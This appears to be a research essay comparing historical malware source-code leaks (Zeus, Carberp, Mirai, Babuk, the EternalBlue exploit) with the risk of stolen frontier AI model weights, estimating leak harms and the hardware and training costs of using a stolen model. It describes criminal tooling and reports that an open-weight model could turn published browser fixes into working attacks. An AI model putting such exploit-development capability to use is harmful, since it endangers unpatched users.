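Fear of a leak pushes the price down further, because sellers who expect the file to be free next month have reason to take whatever they can get today, while buyers have reason to wait. MalwareTech's *Carberp source code, days away from full leak* (2013) describes this happening with another banking trojan. The code first went on sale for around $50,000. As more people got hold of it, they rushed to sell as many copies as they could before it leaked, and some were soon selling it for as little as $2,000. Then people began passing it around for free.

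Carberp also gives a rough check on Raff's estimate. Its complete kit cost $40,000, and its source code was first offered at only 1.25 times that price, while Raff had guessed ten times for Zeus. His multiple looks high by comparison, but by 2013 buyers had watched Zeus leak and had good reason to pay less for anything similar.

The code still had value for the people who used it. Copies were plentiful because the price was low, and a free copy could do the same damage as an expensive one.

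### Who leaked it?

Nobody has established who released the Zeus code, or why. The person usually suspected is Panin's partner Hamza Bendelladj, whom prosecutors accused of cracking SpyEye. In 2016 Krebs on Security guessed that he was responsible, writing "My money is on Bendelladj for that leak as well". Softpedia, reporting on the same court sentences, stated as fact that Bendelladj had leaked Zeus, and put his impact on cybercrime possibly in the tens of billions of dollars. In the statement that Krebs quotes, the Justice Department does not accuse him of leaking Zeus.

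The anonymous commenter who mentioned $7,000 also wrote that "bx1", Bendelladj's nickname, was trying to sell the code. If that is true, he had a copy before the leak, but he also had a good reason not to give it away, at least until the price had collapsed.

The leak may also have been a commercial move. Hoffman (2011), in *Zeus Sourcecode Leak Opens Up New Crimeware Markets*, reported that researchers had suggested somebody released the code to revive demand for more sophisticated versions and for web injects. Sandee suspects that Slavik gave away the source code of a later version in 2014 as a distraction, after the takedown of his botnet. This makes a deliberate release in May 2011 somewhat more plausible, but it is weak evidence because it is only a suspicion about an event three years later.

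The most ordinary explanation, it seems to me, requires only what was already happening in April, with no mastermind behind the leak. Hundreds of people may have had the locked archive, and one of them only had to guess the password or pass it on. Another commenter under Krebs's article later wrote that the source had leaked "without a pass on the archive", which is consistent with this explanation.

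### What the author kept

Slavik had not retired. He was already using a newer Zeus when he gave the old one away.

RSA called this version Zeus 2.1. It checked a digital signature on everything it downloaded, so that a rival or the police could not take over an infected computer by feeding it false instructions. It also kept most of its internal text encoded until use, which made analysis harder. SecurityWeek's *Zeus Gets an Upgrade! New Features Challenge Researchers and Thwart Hostile Takeover* quotes RSA as saying that this version appeared before the merger announcement and had not spread far.

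RSA also got into a server that controlled a custom version of Zeus. According to Krebs on Security (2012), someone set up the botnet in August 2010, two months before Panin's announcement, and more than 200,000 computers reported to it over the following year. One of the four accounts with access to the server was named "Slavik". Anyone can choose an account name, so it proves little by itself, but RSA's Uri Rivner suggested that Slavik might have moved from selling software to renting out infrastructure. In Infosecurity Magazine's *RSA Europe*, Rivner says that this version lacked the usual ability to manipulate the browser, so it may have been a separate project from the private version that Slavik's closest associates used.

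The history of that private version is clearer. Sandee writes that Slavik had worked closely with one criminal group since at least January 2009. After Slavik's "disappearing trick", Sandee adds, the group used a variant whose new features required deep knowledge of the code. *Gameover Zeus* (Sandee, Werner and Peterson, 2015) dates the private builds from September 2010. On 11 September 2011 the group upgraded to what researchers call GameOver Zeus, in which infected computers passed instructions to one another instead of relying on a central server.

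Investigators had more than a nickname to tie this operation to Slavik. The slides by Sandee and colleagues show the same internet address in a September 2011 login to the group's administration panel and in the records of a personal account in Bogachev's name. Two people can share an address, but the investigators also compared forum registrations and posts. This evidence is much stronger than any available about the October 2010 handover.

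GameOver Zeus came from a line that was older than the leak and belonged to the original author. Before those investigators published, at least one careful team, Poland's computer emergency team CERT Polska (2013), had mistaken it for one of the spin-offs that "new authors" made after the leak. Anyone who counts the harm from new Zeus versions after May 2011 has to leave out GameOver Zeus and the estimated $100 million in losses that Sandee attributes to the group behind it.

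Slavik also changed what his customers received. Kit buyers had run their own copy of the builder, but GameOver operators got finished trojans from a web page. Slavik sent out the network's updates himself, using a private cryptographic key. Members usually paid a fee to join and a share of their profits. More than 50 people took part in the group's frauds, and its network held up to 27 botnets, yet an ordinary operator needed neither the source code nor the builder, much as users of a closed AI model don't need its weights.

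### Who controlled the code

Premise 2 of the argument from precedent is that nobody could stop further copying once the file had left its author. The Zeus case supports a weaker version of this. Right after the handover, Slavik and Panin may have been the only holders of the code, in which case they could still have prevented further copying. But Sandee takes the variety of Zeus versions that appeared after official support stopped as a sign that several people had the source.

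The Zeus author lost control of the source code during the resales, because any buyer could resell it and no seller could restrict the others. By the time hundreds of people were sharing the locked archive, I doubt anyone could have found and silenced them all, and the password delayed access by only a few weeks. The spread therefore became irreversible before the famous leak, sometime between October 2010, when an arrest or a change of heart could still have made a difference, and April 2011.

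Sandee and colleagues record a leak only for version 2.0.8.9. They list the builds of the other version as private from September 2010 until June 2014, though they might have missed a quiet sale. For nearly four years, Slavik apparently let dozens of criminals profit from his best code without losing control of it, because he sold them the use of it and kept the code to himself. A thief with stolen model weights could likewise sell answers from the model and keep the weights.

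## What criminals built from leaked code

After the leak, several programmers who had never worked with Slavik changed Zeus and sold their versions. Premise 3 of the argument from precedent also requires that harm grew as a result, which is harder to establish because bank thieves already had other tools.

### Ice IX and the problem of dates

Ice IX was the first commercial kit known to use the Zeus source code. Its author openly told buyers that he had built it on Zeus version 2, according to RSA's *New Trojan Ice IX Written Over Zeus' Ruins* (2011). By August 2011 he was selling version 1.0.5 for $1,800, a price reported in *Ice IX, the first crimeware based on the leaked ZeuS sources* on Securelist, the research site of the security company Kaspersky.

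Ice IX's author mainly promoted its supposed ability to hide from public trackers. A Swiss organisation ran these trackers, which reported the servers controlling Zeus and SpyEye botnets to internet providers and the police. If Ice IX could evade them, a criminal could rent an ordinary server and avoid paying for bulletproof hosting.

The evasion doesn't seem to have worked. A comment published with a repost of RSA's text said it failed completely, and another Kaspersky analyst subtitled Securelist's *Ice IX* "not cool at all". Trend Micro analyst Dela Paz found that Ice IX behaved like Zeus with minor changes. It sold for about half what Slavik had charged for his base Zeus kit.

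RSA says the author first offered Ice IX in late April 2011, before the public leak in May, so the leak can't have prompted it. If the author was telling the truth about his source, he got the code while it was still changing hands privately. Securelist says the program had been in use since the beginning of the year. In that case, he may have had the code before the first known advertisement for it in February, and nobody has explained how.

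That fits poorly with a simple version of premise 3, in which the leak comes first and the derivatives follow. It also shows that a stolen file can do harm without reaching the public internet, since a few private copies were enough for an outsider to bring out a rival kit. Comparing the number of attacks before and after May 2011 would not measure the full effect, because part of it came before that date.

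### Citadel, and what its customers paid for

Citadel was a much better product. The security company Seculert first spotted it on 17 December 2011, seven months after the leak. Krebs on Security (2012) reported that the basic package, a builder and a control panel, cost $2,399 plus $125 a month. The developers said they had fixed bugs in the latest version of Zeus and added full support for stealing passwords from Google's Chrome browser. Citadel could also record video of the victim's screen. It shut itself down on any computer with a Russian or Ukrainian keyboard, almost certainly so that police at home would leave its developers alone.

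For another $395, a buyer could join a service that altered the trojan, for $15 each time, when antivirus programs began to detect it. A buyer who needed this once a week would have paid about $5,070 in total in the first year, more than half of it for upkeep.

Criminals had good reason to pay for upkeep because Slavik had left the open market and Panin was hard to reach. Citadel's developers wrote in their advertisement that without support, products like theirs become "a piece of junk on your hard drive". They gave customers a private website for reporting bugs and suggesting new modules. Other customers could vote on a suggestion and pay half the money in advance.

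A second article by Krebs on Security (2012) describes that website from the inside. It had a help desk that closed at weekends, and nine proposed modules were being put to a vote that February, including one that would remove other criminals' malware from the victim's computer. Seculert had seen at least five new versions of Citadel in less than eight weeks. Its technology chief, Aviv Raff, said a new one appeared about once a week, whereas new versions of Zeus had taken a month or more. RSA, quoted in eWeek's *Citadel Developers Restrict Malware's Availability on Underground Markets*, said that four major upgrades had fixed a long list of faults inherited from Zeus.

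The leak gave Citadel's makers a working trojan, and they added the maintenance that leaked code lacks. In June 2013 Microsoft took legal action against more than 1,400 Citadel botnets. Its preliminary figures, reported by Krebs on Security (2013), suggested that this had freed at least 1.25 million computers, or roughly 900 per botnet, so Citadel had many small operators. These figures measure infections rather than losses, and even without Citadel, some of the computers would presumably have ended up in another botnet.

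A team as organised as Citadel's could probably have written a trojan without the leaked code, since Panin had written SpyEye largely by himself. It would have taken them longer, and the delay might have mattered because customers were looking for a new supplier. Some SpyEye users had already moved to Ice IX. An unsupported tool was a poor substitute even when it cost almost nothing. Bodmer reported in *SpyEye being kicked to the curb by its customers?* that his company had identified just 11 new criminal operators using the cracked SpyEye builder by the third quarter of 2011.

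The leak may also have kept prices down. The complete Carberp kit, which took a team of more than 20 to write, cost many times Citadel's basic price. But SpyEye had been cheap even before Panin received the Zeus code.

Citadel's makers stopped selling it openly because they feared the police, and decided to sell mainly to people whom existing customers would vouch for, according to iTnews' *Citadel trojan goes off grid*. The Zeus code leaked in 2011 was still free to anyone, but Citadel, the best malware built on it, was now hard to buy.

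A worm called Ramnit is stronger evidence of added harm. It had been spreading across networks since January 2010, and in July 2011 it made up 17.3% of the malicious software that the security company Symantec detected. The following month, eWeek's *Malware With Zeus Bank Fraud Features Discovered in the Wild* reported that someone appeared to have added parts of Zeus to it. Ramnit's operators already had the infected computers, and the Zeus code gave them a better way to rob the owners.

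*Online Banking Fraud and Target Selection by Cybercriminals* (Tajalizadehkhoob et al., 2014) studied the instructions in 11,000 Zeus configuration files, dating from 2009 to early 2013, to see whether attacks rose. Counting attacks in these files is much better than counting infections, but it leaves out criminals who weren't using Zeus. Even a level count of Zeus attacks wouldn't show that the leak had no effect, because attacks might otherwise have fallen after Slavik's departure.

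### Carberp, Mirai and Babuk

The same questions apply to three later leaks: how the code got out, who used it, what they made with it and what damage followed.

**Carberp**'s source code became freely available in June 2013, after its price had collapsed. Earlier that month, one seller said he was helping a developer who was short of money. CSIS compiled the leaked code and found that it worked, according to BetaNews' *Source code for Carberp security threat leaks into the wild*. The two-gigabyte archive also contained parts of other criminals' software, including Citadel, which was itself built from leaked code.

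Krebs on Security reported that the gang had used Carberp to take an estimated $250 million from banks. They stole the money before the leak, so the figure shows how effective the tool was when its creators used it and doesn't measure the harm other people did with a copy. In June 2013, experts could only predict that new hybrids would follow.

**Mirai** took over home routers, security cameras and video recorders by trying factory-set passwords, and its operators used the devices to flood websites with traffic until the sites stopped working. On 30 September 2016 a forum user called Anna-senpai published the source code. Imperva's *Breaking Down Mirai* mentions speculation that he wanted to hide his tracks after an enormous attack on Brian Krebs's website. If so, he released his own code rather than stolen code, so that he would no longer be the only person who had it.

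The best evidence on what happened after the release of Mirai's source code comes from *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, in which Antonakakis, April and colleagues followed the malware for seven months. They found 33 clusters of control servers that shared no infrastructure. Some operators may have run more than one cluster, so we can't tell from this figure how many criminals were involved. They also recorded 15,194 attacks on 5,046 victims up to the end of February 2017, but we can't tell from this total whether attacks increased after the release, because the monitoring of attack commands began only three days before it.

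The original Mirai botnet attacked Krebs and the French hosting company OVH in September. On 21 October, within three weeks of the code becoming freely available, a separate cluster attacked Dyn, a company that helps browsers find the addresses of websites. The attack disrupted access to Amazon, Netflix, Twitter and other sites, though the attacker was probably targeting PlayStation's gaming servers and the wider disruption was unintended. The cluster was the largest by the researchers' measure of traffic, even though its operator appears to have used the code unchanged.

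Mirai had already infected between 200,000 and 300,000 devices in September, and the release of its code didn't by itself raise that number much. New operators were competing for the same badly protected devices. Mirai removed competing malware from the devices it infected, and some operators attacked one another's control servers. Infections peaked at 600,000 in late November, after a variant added a way into home routers that wasn't in the published code. The German company Deutsche Telekom patched its routers quickly, and by the end of February the total had fallen to about 100,000.

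*Tracking Mirai variants* (2018) reports that over the following year and a half other groups set up their own botnets, most of them exact descendants of the original.

**Babuk** was ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment to unlock them. One of its operators leaked the code in September 2021, according to SecurityWeek's *Leaked Babuk Code Fuels New Wave of VMware ESXi Ransomware*. The valuable part was a version for ESXi, VMware software that runs many virtual computers on one physical server, so a criminal who locks the server locks everything on it. Most ransomware programmers knew Windows, but ESXi ransomware has to be written for a system close to Linux.

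For some months there was little sign of anyone using the leaked Babuk code. Then, between mid-2022 and mid-2023, ten ransomware families appeared with ESXi programs based on it, according to SentinelOne's *Hypervisor Ransomware*, which compared each program with a clean compiled copy of Babuk. Groups with fewer resources tended to change the code least. Trend Micro's *New Linux-Based Ransomware Cheerscrypt Targets EXSi Devices* describes heavier customisation in Cheerscrypt, a well-known family.

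Conti, a large and disciplined gang, may have been the most interesting user of the leaked code. Its leaked chats show that in early 2021 it couldn't get its own ESXi program to work. A Conti program for ESXi appeared in April 2022, seven months after the Babuk leak, and its likely predecessor closely resembled Babuk. Criminal records rarely allow such a close before-and-after comparison. But SentinelOne also considered another explanation for the resemblance, that Babuk, Conti and a third gang, REvil, had hired the same developer. REvil already had an ESXi program in June 2021, before the leak.

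Criminals have also kept using the Babuk name after the gang's end. Allender and Sirokova (2025), of the security company Rapid7, traced an operation called Babuk Locker 2.0 to two groups that claimed attacks under that label. Criminals can use a famous name without using any of the code, so names are a bad guide to how many derivatives exist.

| | Carberp, 2013 | Mirai, 2016 | Babuk, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
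| How the code got out | Offered for sale, then posted free | Published by its author | Leaked by an insider |
| Who used it | Unclear | Rival botnet operators | Mostly smaller ransomware groups, perhaps Conti |
| Derivatives | No count | 33 separate clusters in the study, including the original | 10 families with ESXi versions |
| Damage | About $250 million, before the leak | Dyn outage by a separate cluster; 15,194 attacks in all | No total |

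### What copied code can and can't prove

Comparing programs line by line seems a more objective way to find derivatives than relying on names and advertisements. Calleja and colleagues used two tools to do this. One compared the structure of programs, so it could detect a copied passage even if someone had renamed everything in it. The other looked for identical text.

The structural tool flagged 7,655 matches among 115 C and C++ projects. The researchers checked them by hand and kept 984. Half of the copied passages were 17 lines or shorter, but a few very long ones raised the average to 112. About 80% of the passages appeared in only two files. Malware writers do copy each other, but mostly in small pieces, and they had not all borrowed from a single leaked program.

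Two programs can share a long stretch of code without one being built from the other. Carberp, which leaked in 2013, shares 3,054 lines with Rovnix, which is dated to 2014, but the same lines also appear in Remhead, from 2004. They define structures for working with Windows internals, and both Carberp and Rovnix could easily have taken them from an older source. The two programs also share some data with Git, a legitimate programming tool.

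Code comparison can also understate copying. Calleja and colleagues treated KINS as a known relative of Zeus, and CIO's *Leak of ZeusVM malware building tool might cause botnet surge* also describes it as based on Zeus. Yet the comparison found only 37 passages shared with Zeus, averaging 57 lines each, or about 2,100 of KINS's 89,460 lines. Either KINS's developer rewrote most of what he took, or the tools missed a lot of it.

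Real copying can also happen without a leak. Tilon, a trojan discovered in 2012, was largely SpyEye under another name. SPAMfighter's *Fox-IT Reveals that Author of SpyEye Developed Tilon Trojan* (2014) reports that the security company Fox-IT concluded that Tilon's makers had SpyEye's source code, and that Panin, SpyEye's author, was probably one of them. If he was, counting Tilon as the work of outsiders would wrongly attribute it to the spread of SpyEye's code.

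### The Shadow Brokers leak

The effect of the Zeus leak is hard to isolate because bank thieves had several trojans to choose from in 2011. In April 2017, a different kind of leak released something with almost no substitutes.

An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw in other software. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had one called EternalBlue, which worked against the file-sharing system in Windows. It could take full control of a computer over a network without the user clicking on anything, and about 400 million computers were vulnerable. NSA analysts reportedly spent nearly a year finding the flaw and writing the code. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers stole EternalBlue along with other NSA tools and released it publicly on 14 April 2017.

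North Korean hackers used EternalBlue, a leaked NSA exploit, in WannaCry on 12 May 2017, and Russian hackers used it in NotPetya on 27 June. Both were worms, programs that spread from computer to computer by themselves. WannaCry encrypted files for ransom. NotPetya also displayed a ransom demand, but its victims had no way to recover their files. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates the damage at about $1 billion for WannaCry and $10 billion for NotPetya.

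Halstead and Righetti, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, call this a natural experiment. In the data they use, which run from 1998 to 2023, these are the only major worm attacks after 2009, and both came within eleven weeks of the leak. WannaCry also provides a smaller before-and-after comparison. In February 2017 researchers found an early version that had no way of spreading. Three months later it had EternalBlue and was searching the internet for new victims on its own.

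The EternalBlue case fits the argument from precedent better than Zeus does, because at least one recipient probably couldn't have made the stolen part. Someone who wanted a banking trojan in 2011 could write one, as Panin had done, but writing another EternalBlue was far harder. Halstead and Righetti surveyed a small group of experts and forecasters about what different attackers could do in a year. The median expert gave a team of 100 government hackers a 27% chance of producing an exploit of this quality, and the median forecaster gave 70%. That category includes the North Korean group. Halstead and Righetti's own estimate was 33%. Only four experts answered that round, so these are rough guesses.

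Russia is different, since it is thought to have probably been able to make such exploits itself. It may have used the leaked ones to save its own for spying, because an exploit tends to become less useful once a spectacular attack has drawn attention to it. The Shadow Brokers' exploits were going to become less useful anyway. Microsoft had released a patch on 14 March that protected computers from EternalBlue if they installed it. If this is right, the leak still added harm for Russia's victims, because it let Russia launch a reckless attack without using up its own exploits.

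The Russian hackers had been working on NotPetya since December 2016 and may have had the NSA exploits by February, before the public leak. As with Ice IX, private circulation could have been enough. NotPetya also did not depend entirely on NSA code. It first got into companies through Ukrainian accounting software, and it could infect patched computers using passwords it collected with a freely available tool. Some of the $10 billion in losses might have happened even without EternalBlue.

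The leak also helped amateurs much less than one might fear. Many hobbyists could download the same files in April 2017, but none of them produced anything like WannaCry before most computers were patched. The closest was EternalRocks, a worm that used seven of the leaked tools but carried nothing destructive, and its developer shut it down within weeks. Building the rest of a worm still took skill, even though the exploit was probably the hardest part.

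### Would the harm have come anyway?

A strong objection is that capable criminals would have invented these things for themselves. BASHLITE, an older family of malware, was guessing the passwords of connected devices before Mirai did it better. The ESXi programs of four big ransomware gangs, ALPHV, Black Basta, Hive and LockBit, show no obvious similarity to Babuk's. The leaks changed little for groups like these, so their crimes shouldn't count as harm from a leak.

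But the objection applies only to criminals who could have written the code themselves. It doesn't cover the small ransomware groups that used Babuk nearly unchanged, or Conti if its own efforts had really failed. And if a gang would have needed another year to write its own program, the leak is still responsible for a year of extra attacks, even though it made no difference in the long run.

Sceptics can also point out that most of the copies were bad. Ice IX changed little of the Zeus code, and one of its features didn't work. A typical buyer of leaked code lacked Slavik's skill, and Hutchings and Clayton found that beginners struggled even to configure Zeus.

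Bad code can still be dangerous. WannaCry was full of mistakes, including an accidental kill switch that a researcher found within hours, but it still did about $1 billion of damage. One Mirai cluster evolved very rapidly but ranked only 19th of 33 by traffic, while the cluster that attacked Dyn had apparently changed nothing. The copied part only had to work against the available victims. This objection is stronger for the banking trojans, because their users needed regular updates to get past antivirus programs.

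Defenders can also read leaked code. The Babuk leak allowed researchers to release a free decryption tool about two months later. Antonakakis and colleagues used Mirai's published code to design their measurements, and SentinelOne needed a copy of Babuk for its comparison. A fair account of a leak should subtract these benefits from the harm.

The benefits to defenders didn't cancel out the harm. The ten Babuk-based families were found long after the decryption tool came out. With EternalBlue, defenders had a patch, which was even better than having the code, a month before the public leak and nearly two months before WannaCry, but a great many organisations hadn't installed it. Knowing how an attack works helps only if somebody can secure the vulnerable machines. Deutsche Telekom could update its own customers' routers, but nobody could do that for every cheap camera in the world.

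Stolen model weights would probably help defenders less than leaked malware does. The company that trained the model is best placed to build defences, and it already has the weights to study. Outside researchers would learn something from a copy.

### When a leak added most harm

The leaks that mattered most supplied the one part a group lacked. Ramnit's operators had infected computers but no good tool for bank theft. Conti had skilled staff and access to victims, but apparently no working program for ESXi. The North Korean hackers had ransomware that couldn't spread. A beginner with the same file still lacked nearly everything else, so a leak can help an established gang a lot and hobbyists very little, though people worry more about hobbyists.

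Leaked code also helped criminals more when it was hard to replace. Several trojans were already on the market, so one more was at best a convenience, but few people could have written the EternalBlue exploit.

The victims' defences also affected how much work leaked code needed. Mirai needed no improvement because its targets still had their factory passwords, and EternalBlue kept working on computers whose owners hadn't installed the patch. Bank thieves faced antivirus companies that constantly updated their products, so a leaked program was worth much more to them once someone took over its maintenance, as Citadel's makers did for a fee.

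## What it costs to run and to reproduce a frontier model

Someone who downloaded the Zeus source code in May 2011 could compile it on an ordinary PC, and the trojans then ran on the victims' computers. Writing a rival to Zeus was harder, but Aleksandr Panin wrote SpyEye largely by himself. Running and training a frontier AI model both cost much more, and these costs affect the argument from precedent in opposite ways. High running costs mean fewer people can use a stolen copy, but because training is also expensive, fewer people can get an equivalent model without stealing it.

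### The hardware for one copy

A large model runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit in the memory of the chips that do the calculating. These are usually GPUs, processors that carry out a great many simple calculations at once. The rule for how much memory they need is short:

memory = parameters × bytes per parameter + working memory

Parameters are the numbers that make up the weights. Each takes two bytes when stored in 16 bits, or half a byte when stored in 4 bits. Working memory mostly holds intermediate results for the text the model is processing, so it grows with the length of the text and the number of people using the model.

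Developers of closed frontier models generally keep their sizes secret, so this calculation uses an open-weight model. *Kimi K3*, the Chinese company Moonshot AI's description of a model it announced in July 2026, lists 2.8 trillion parameters with weights in a 4-bit format. At half a byte per parameter, that is 1.4 terabytes. The chip maker NVIDIA (2026) lists the download for its own version at about 1.6 terabytes. The file is larger because some parts of the model keep a higher precision and 4-bit formats need extra numbers for scaling.

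A 1.6-terabyte frontier model takes about three and a half hours to transfer over a connection of 1 gigabit per second, and a day and a half at a tenth of that speed. The Zeus source code had 61,752 lines. At 40 characters a line, that would come to about 2.5 megabytes, which would take a fiftieth of a second over the faster connection. But even a day and a half is not long to wait for a frontier model, so size alone wouldn't stop people from passing copies around.

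Running the model is the expensive part. NVIDIA tested its version of K3 on eight of its B300 GPUs, which have 288 gigabytes of memory each, or 2.3 terabytes in total. That leaves about 0.7 terabytes for working memory once the model is loaded. According to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), a B300 cost $10.85 an hour to rent on 28 November. Renting eight for a month of 730 hours would cost about $63,000.

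Cheaper chips don't necessarily lower the cost of running the model. A B200 cost $9.52 an hour, but eight have only about 1.5 terabytes of memory, slightly less than the size of the model file. The user would need eight more, raising the bill to about $111,000 a month. In theory, 24 of the older H100 chips could hold the model for about $52,000 a month, but it would run more slowly and need three servers. These prices can change quickly. The price of another chip, the H200, rose 14.7% in one week.

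Storing the parameters at lower precision greatly reduces the cost. The next table applies the formula to a model of K3's size, with enough B300s to leave some room for working memory.

| Bits per parameter | Size of weights | Transfer at 1 gigabit per second | B300 GPUs | Monthly rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5.6 TB | 12.4 hours | 24 | $190,000 |
| 8 | 2.8 TB | 6.2 hours | 16 | $127,000 |
| 4 | 1.4 TB | 3.1 hours | 8 | $63,000 |
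| 2 | 0.7 TB | 1.6 hours | 4 | $32,000 |

Storing a model's weights in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts the rent by two-thirds. K3 already has this saving because Moonshot trained it to work with 4-bit weights. NVIDIA then lowered the precision of some remaining parts, and the scores on six tests changed by less than one percentage point. Going down to 2 bits would probably do more damage, since K3 wasn't trained for it. A thief who stole a 16-bit model could convert it to a lower precision, so the top row of the table overstates the thief's costs.

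Models also differ in size. In October, Stanciuc (2026) reported the release of Mistral Large 4 in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. At 4 bits, the model would take up half a terabyte and run comfortably on four B300s. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) mentions a rumour that Anthropic's Mythos has 10 trillion parameters. If so, it would take up 5 terabytes at 4 bits and cost about $190,000 a month to run.

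Most people who used Zeus could not have afforded even the K3 bill, which is at least 350 times what they paid for a bulletproof server. But "Soldier", the SpyEye customer who reportedly made $3.2 million in six months, could have rented the eight B300s for those six months with 12% of his takings. An attacker with one target may need them for less than a month, and a week costs about $14,600, less than a Zeus kit with every add-on in 2010. The cost of hardware would therefore exclude hobbyists and small-time thieves, but not a successful gang and certainly not a government. Some criminals would avoid the bill by stealing computing power as well as the weights.

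Running a frontier model is technically difficult as well as expensive. Even NVIDIA's ready-made package for K3 had to include a patch to make it work. A stolen closed model would have no public software written for it, so the thief would have to take the company's own software or write a replacement. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) surveyed 1,411 developers about the difficulties of using open models. The most common complaint, from 27%, was the cost of infrastructure or computing, and 23% mentioned the complexity of deployment. Those developers had documentation and could ask for help in public.

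The barrier also depends on the model. Mozilla found that the best open-weight model that could run on a single GPU scored 23 points below the leading model on one widely used index, while the best that could run on a single server scored only ten points below. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a summary of the research group's findings, includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough for a consumer GPU match frontier performance within a year. A criminal who can't afford to run this year's best model may be able to run an equally capable one on a gaming computer next year.

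### Why large operators pay less per answer

Renting eight B300s costs $86.80 an hour, however many people use them. NVIDIA's settings for K3 allow 32 requests at once, so 32 people splitting the rent would each pay $2.71 an hour, though they would get slower answers than a single user.

Sharing also makes better use of the GPUs. A model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the GPUs have to read weights from memory for every token. This often takes longer than the arithmetic. If several requests need the same weights at the same time, the GPUs can read those weights once for all the requests.

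How much this saves depends on the model's design. K3 divides most of its parameters into groups called experts. Each layer that uses experts has 896 of them, and only 16 process any one token. This reduces computation, since only 104 billion of the 2.8 trillion parameters are active for each token, but all 2.8 trillion have to stay in memory because the next token may need different experts.

If each request used experts at random, 32 requests would need about 393 of the 896 experts in a layer. The GPUs would read about 25 times as much as for one request and produce 32 times as much text, which is only a small saving. With 1,000 requests, they would need practically all 896 experts and would read 56 times as much to produce 1,000 times as much text. Real requests don't use experts at random, and the rest of the model behaves differently, but the advantage clearly goes to whoever has many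 users and enough GPUs to serve them together.

A gang could use some of the machine's capacity by running many AI agents at once. It would still have to pay for the machine when the agents had no work, while a company with customers worldwide can keep its GPUs busy day and night.

The market in 2026 was also becoming harder for small operators. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reported that GPU rents rose over the year while the price of AI output fell, and attributed the fall to cheap open-weight models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. A thief selling answers from a stolen model would have higher costs than those companies, and would have to compete with their prices unless he found customers they turned away.

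### What it costs to train one

Running a model takes only a tiny fraction of the chips its developer needed to train it. Epoch AI estimates how many arithmetic operations went into training various models, and one can convert these estimates into the cost of renting chips. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If it achieves 40% of that in practice, an hour's rental at $2.95 buys 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations.

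| Model | Released | Estimated operations | Rent at November 2026 prices | Epoch's capability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (closed) | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | about $1 billion | 147 |
| GPT-5 (closed) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | about $135 million | 150 |
| Kimi K2.5 (open-weight) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | about $12 million | 148 |

These figures are very rough. Epoch AI labels the estimates for the two closed models speculative, and the conversion leaves out salaries, data and failed experiments. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) says leading US laboratories invest billions in computing for training.

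Training even the cheapest model in the table is far beyond a lone programmer's means. The 24 H100s that are barely enough to run K3 would take about 19 years to train the smaller K2.5. Panin said he wrote the first version of SpyEye in a few months of long days.

This difference changes what a stolen copy is worth. A sensible buyer won't pay more for a copy than it would cost to get something equally good another way. In 2011, the alternative to buying the Zeus source code was to hire a programmer for some months or buy a rival kit for a few thousand dollars, which kept the limit on its price fairly low. For a state or company that would otherwise have to train a frontier model, the limit could be hundreds of millions of dollars, enough to fund a very long hacking operation or a very large bribe.

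Ordinary criminals have a lower maximum price for stolen weights than buyers who would otherwise train their own model, because they only care how much they can earn with the weights.

The high cost of training also weakens the objection that criminals would have done the same harm without the stolen weights. Many criminals who used leaked Zeus code could have bought or written another trojan, but no gang that fails to steal a frontier model will train its own. In this respect the weights are more like EternalBlue, the stolen NSA exploit that few attackers could have made themselves.

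But a few companies do train comparable models independently, and some of them publish the weights. Kimi K2.5 came out about half a year after Grok 4 and was trained with roughly one-eightieth of the estimated computation. The two scored about the same on Epoch's scale, with uncertainty ranges that overlap almost entirely. Part of the difference in computation may be that Grok 4's training was unusually wasteful, but catching up with a frontier model seems to take much less computation than building the first one. Criminals can't take advantage of that directly, but they can wait for another company to catch up and publish its weights.

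### How long a stolen model would stay ahead

Epoch AI estimated in May that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January 2026. The estimate uses a score that combines many tests and adjusts for their difficulty. The average gap was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and had widened slightly since October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Mozilla estimated a lag of 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models can complete.

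Other comparisons suggest a longer lag. *Open-weight models* reports a gap of six to seven months in cyber capabilities as of October 2026. The British government's AI safety institute put it at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). FutureSearch cites an American government evaluation that put a leading Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind.

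The choice of tests accounts for some of the disagreement. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen, whether they mean to or not.

All these figures measure how long ago closed models reached the level that open-weight models have now. A thief would care more about how long open-weight models will take to match the model he has stolen, because until then his copy gives him something other people can't download. If closed models are improving at an increasing rate, that will take longer than the lag these figures measure.

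scaling01 estimated both. Kimi K3 was about 4.4 to 5.3 months behind by the backward measure. By the forward one, Chinese models were on course to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its launch. The forecast depends on extending trend lines and on a converted score for Mythos Preview, so it could easily be wrong by several months. The delay might also be longer than past trends suggest. EconoTimes reported in November 2026 that US limits on advanced computing could hold up the next models from Moonshot and Z.AI, another Chinese developer.

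A thief inside the company could gain a little more time. Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview six weeks before the launch, though it may not have been the final one.

A stolen frontier model would therefore be between four months and a year ahead of any model that anyone can download. That is long enough to do serious damage, since WannaCry and NotPetya both struck within eleven weeks of the EternalBlue leak. But downloadable models can now do harm too, which reduces an attacker's need for a stolen one. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.AI, could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

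### Distillation

A developer can also learn from a rival's model without taking the weights. In distillation, the developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. It can also use the stronger model to grade the weaker model's work. The technique is common and often legitimate, and companies use it to make smaller versions of their own models.
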